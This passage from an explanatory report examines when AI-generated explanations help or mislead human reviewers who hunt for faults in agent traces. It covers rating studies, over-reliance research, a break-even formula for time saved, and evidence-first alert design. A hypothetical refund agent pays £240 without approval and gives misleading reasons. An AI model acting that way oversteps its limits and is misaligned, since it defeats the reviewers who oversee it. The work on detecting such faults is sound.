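Asking people whether they liked an explanation is much easier than timing how quickly they find faults. The ASQ-IT and RLExplorer studies collected such ratings, and both show why a developer shouldn't rely on them alone. ASQ-IT's users were more satisfied than the people who watched HIGHLIGHTS and said they felt in control, but their final scores were not clearly better. One ASQ-IT user became more confident in an answer that was only partly right, which Amitai and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias.

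In the RLExplorer study, 92% of participants found the tool easy to use and 86% were strongly willing to use it again. They gave these ratings just after the tool had helped them find faults they had missed by hand, so high ratings were to be expected. The ratings don't measure how often warnings misled participants, and the human study didn't count false warnings.

Ratings are still useful because people may stop using a tool they dislike, even if it helps them find faults faster, and the developer will want to know why. In a separate study of ASQ-IT with members of the public, people generally rated the tool as effective but were neutral about its efficiency, and several asked for fewer options. Those requests are useful for designing the next version, but the efficiency ratings don't measure how long people took.

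### When a reason leads people astray

An explanation can make a fault harder to find. In a focus group for *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), practitioners discussed reports in which language-model agents explained why software tests had failed. They warned that a plausible but wrong conclusion could draw attention to an irrelevant cause and keep influencing the investigation after they had put the report aside. If the report describes something as normal, one participant said, "you might not even think about looking there." These are practitioners' impressions, without a measurement of how often this happened or how much time was lost.

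Bansal and colleagues (2021) measured a similar effect in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, where people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from a law-school admission test with advice from a model. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and did not make them more accurate than they were with the advice alone. Researchers use the term over-reliance for accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. Amitai, Avni and Amir (2023) note in *ASQ-IT*, an earlier version of their paper, that over-reliance occurs even when people get explanations, and they cite evidence that letting people explore for themselves can reduce it.

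In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit. In their experiments, people solved mazes with suggestions from an AI system. When the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The explanation made little difference on easy mazes, which people could just as well solve themselves. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld argue more generally that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they make the AI's answer possible to verify, and that most explanations don't do this.

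These results are compatible. An explanation of a law-school question may be nearly as hard to evaluate as the question itself, so people are tempted to accept it because it sounds reasonable. A route through a maze is easy to check because people can trace it with a finger and see any wrong turn.

Both situations arise when reviewers look for faults. A reviewer needs only seconds to compare the refund agent's line "each lamp is under the limit" with the policy's definition of the amount, while finding the misreading in a long trace could take much longer, so this explanation should save time. But if the agent writes that the customer couldn't wait because of financial hardship, the explanation would probably waste time, because investigating the customer's circumstances is harder than noticing that the ticket has no approval.

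### When an explanation saves time on average

Suppose a reviewer needs 20 minutes to find a fault unaided, 10 with a correct explanation, and 40 with a wrong one, because they follow the wrong lead before starting again. If p is the share of explanations that are correct, the average time is

10p + 40(1 − p) = 40 − 30p.

A reviewer who needs 20 minutes without explanations saves time on average only if more than two thirds of the explanations are correct. If 80% are correct, the reviewer needs 16 minutes on average and saves four. If half are correct, the average rises to 25 minutes, and the reviewer would do better to ignore them.

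In general, explanations save time if

p > (W − U) / (W − C),

where U is the time without an explanation, C the time with a correct one, and W the time with a wrong one. The retailer can lower this threshold by making wrong explanations easier to reject. The following figures keep the other two times at 20 and 10 minutes.

| Time with a wrong explanation | Share of explanations that must be correct |
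|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 67% |
| 30 minutes | 50% |
| 25 minutes | 33% |
| 22 minutes | 17% |

In the last row, the reviewer takes two minutes to see that the explanation is wrong and then finds the fault unaided. An explanation that is usually wrong can still be worth reading if the reviewer can reject it that quickly. The threshold was only 20% in the example with five possible causes of the refund because a wrong explanation led the developer to run just one extra test. Over-reliance raises W, because people who trust a wrong explanation take longer to abandon it.

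The retailer has to measure p, and a small sample can give a misleading estimate. If 24 of 30 explanations are correct, the share is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 91%. That range includes values below two thirds, so the retailer couldn't yet be confident that explanations save time in the 40-minute case.

An evaluation should also calculate the share of explanations that are right separately for each kind of fault. Suppose explanations are right 95% of the time for faults that take 5 minutes to find unaided, but 40% of the time for faults that take an hour. The overall share could be high even though explanations are usually wrong about the faults that take up most of the reviewers' time.

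The formula leaves out the serious risk that a reviewer given a wrong explanation never finds the real cause. Someone who accepts the wrong cause after 10 minutes and closes the case looks as fast as someone with a correct explanation, but the fault remains. The retailer can catch these cases on planted faults because it knows the right answer. For real faults, it has to check whether the repair worked.

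### Showing the evidence so that people can check it

The experiments suggest several ways to make a wrong explanation cheap to reject, although researchers have mostly tested them as parts of whole tools.

Each claim should be short and link directly to the steps in the trace that support it. Queen and colleagues found that a complete record isn't enough if the evidence is scattered. They altered 25 of 50 claims about each of three research agents' work and had language-model auditors look for the false ones using the stored records. One report gave the share of the data covered by one colour band as 58.7%, when the true figure was 44.3%. Only three of six auditors caught this, because the relevant summary pointed to another file for the true figure. In another case, all three auditors missed that the report had dropped a warning, which could only be seen by connecting several separate experiments.

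The auditors were programs, but a person in a hurry would probably miss the same kinds of faults. The strongest auditor had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.965 when given DiscoveryAgent's own record, which links the steps together, and 0.268 when given only the report. The refund agent's alerts should therefore show the relevant policy line and ticket entry, not just name the files that contain them.

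The tool should also show the evidence before its verdict. A reviewer who first reads "the payment was normal" may not look at the payment, as the practitioners in the focus group feared. If the reviewer first sees that the agent paid £240 and that the ticket has no approval, they can form a view before the tool offers one. The tool could also ask the reviewer to guess before it shows its conclusion. Amitai and colleagues cite evidence that making people think first reduces over-reliance. Asking for a guess takes time, so it makes most sense for serious cases.

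Showing alternatives lets the reviewer prove an explanation wrong. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their first idea about the trigger, compared with one of the five people who watched HIGHLIGHTS. An ASQ-IT user who suspected lane 2 could ask for clips of the car in lane 2 without another car alongside. A HIGHLIGHTS user would see such a clip only by chance, and one complained that a hundred more videos "wouldn't help me because I need to refute." Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's system answers a "why did" question by comparing the bot's action with its second-best option, so the user doesn't have to think of an alternative.

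For the failed lamp refund from the section on locating faults, an alert could show the following, from top to bottom:

| Part of the alert | Content |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Step 2 found a lamp in the March order and a chair in the May order. Step 3 passed on the May number. At step 5, the payments tool replied that the order contained no lamp. |
| Claim | The order agent passed on the wrong order at step 3. |
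| Alternatives | The search result may not have shown what each order contained. The customer may have given the May number herself. |
| Test | Run the agents again from step 3 with the March number. |

A reviewer can check the claim in perhaps a minute by opening steps 2 and 3. If the search result didn't show what was in the orders, the first alternative is right, and the retailer should fix the search tool.

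The test at the bottom depends on a record that someone can replay. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) studied people who use agents to help find problems in AI systems, and practitioners interviewed for it wanted this too. One asked whether she could replay a successful attack after a repair "to reproduce the same conditions". Another described a cycle of testing, fixing, retesting and comparing the results. An alert that stores the starting point of its test would let the retailer confirm the repair as well as the diagnosis.

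Reviewers should also be able to question the tool and dispute its answers. When one participant in the DiscoveryAgent study pointed to a figure that contradicted an error the audit agent had reported, the agent withdrew its claim. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a tool with synchronised videos of a mission from the person's and the agent's points of view, and a language model that answers questions. Someone who sees the agent chopping more wood than the pair need for a house can ask which phase of its plan it was in. The language model answers from a document describing how the agent makes decisions. If that document is out of date, the answer will be wrong, but the person can compare it with the videos.

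The retailer can test these choices one at a time with the faults it has already planted. For example, it could give half its reviewers alerts with the evidence first and the other half the same alerts with the claim first, to find out whether the order matters. Some of the claims should be wrong, because the main expected benefit of putting the evidence first is that people reject wrong claims sooner.
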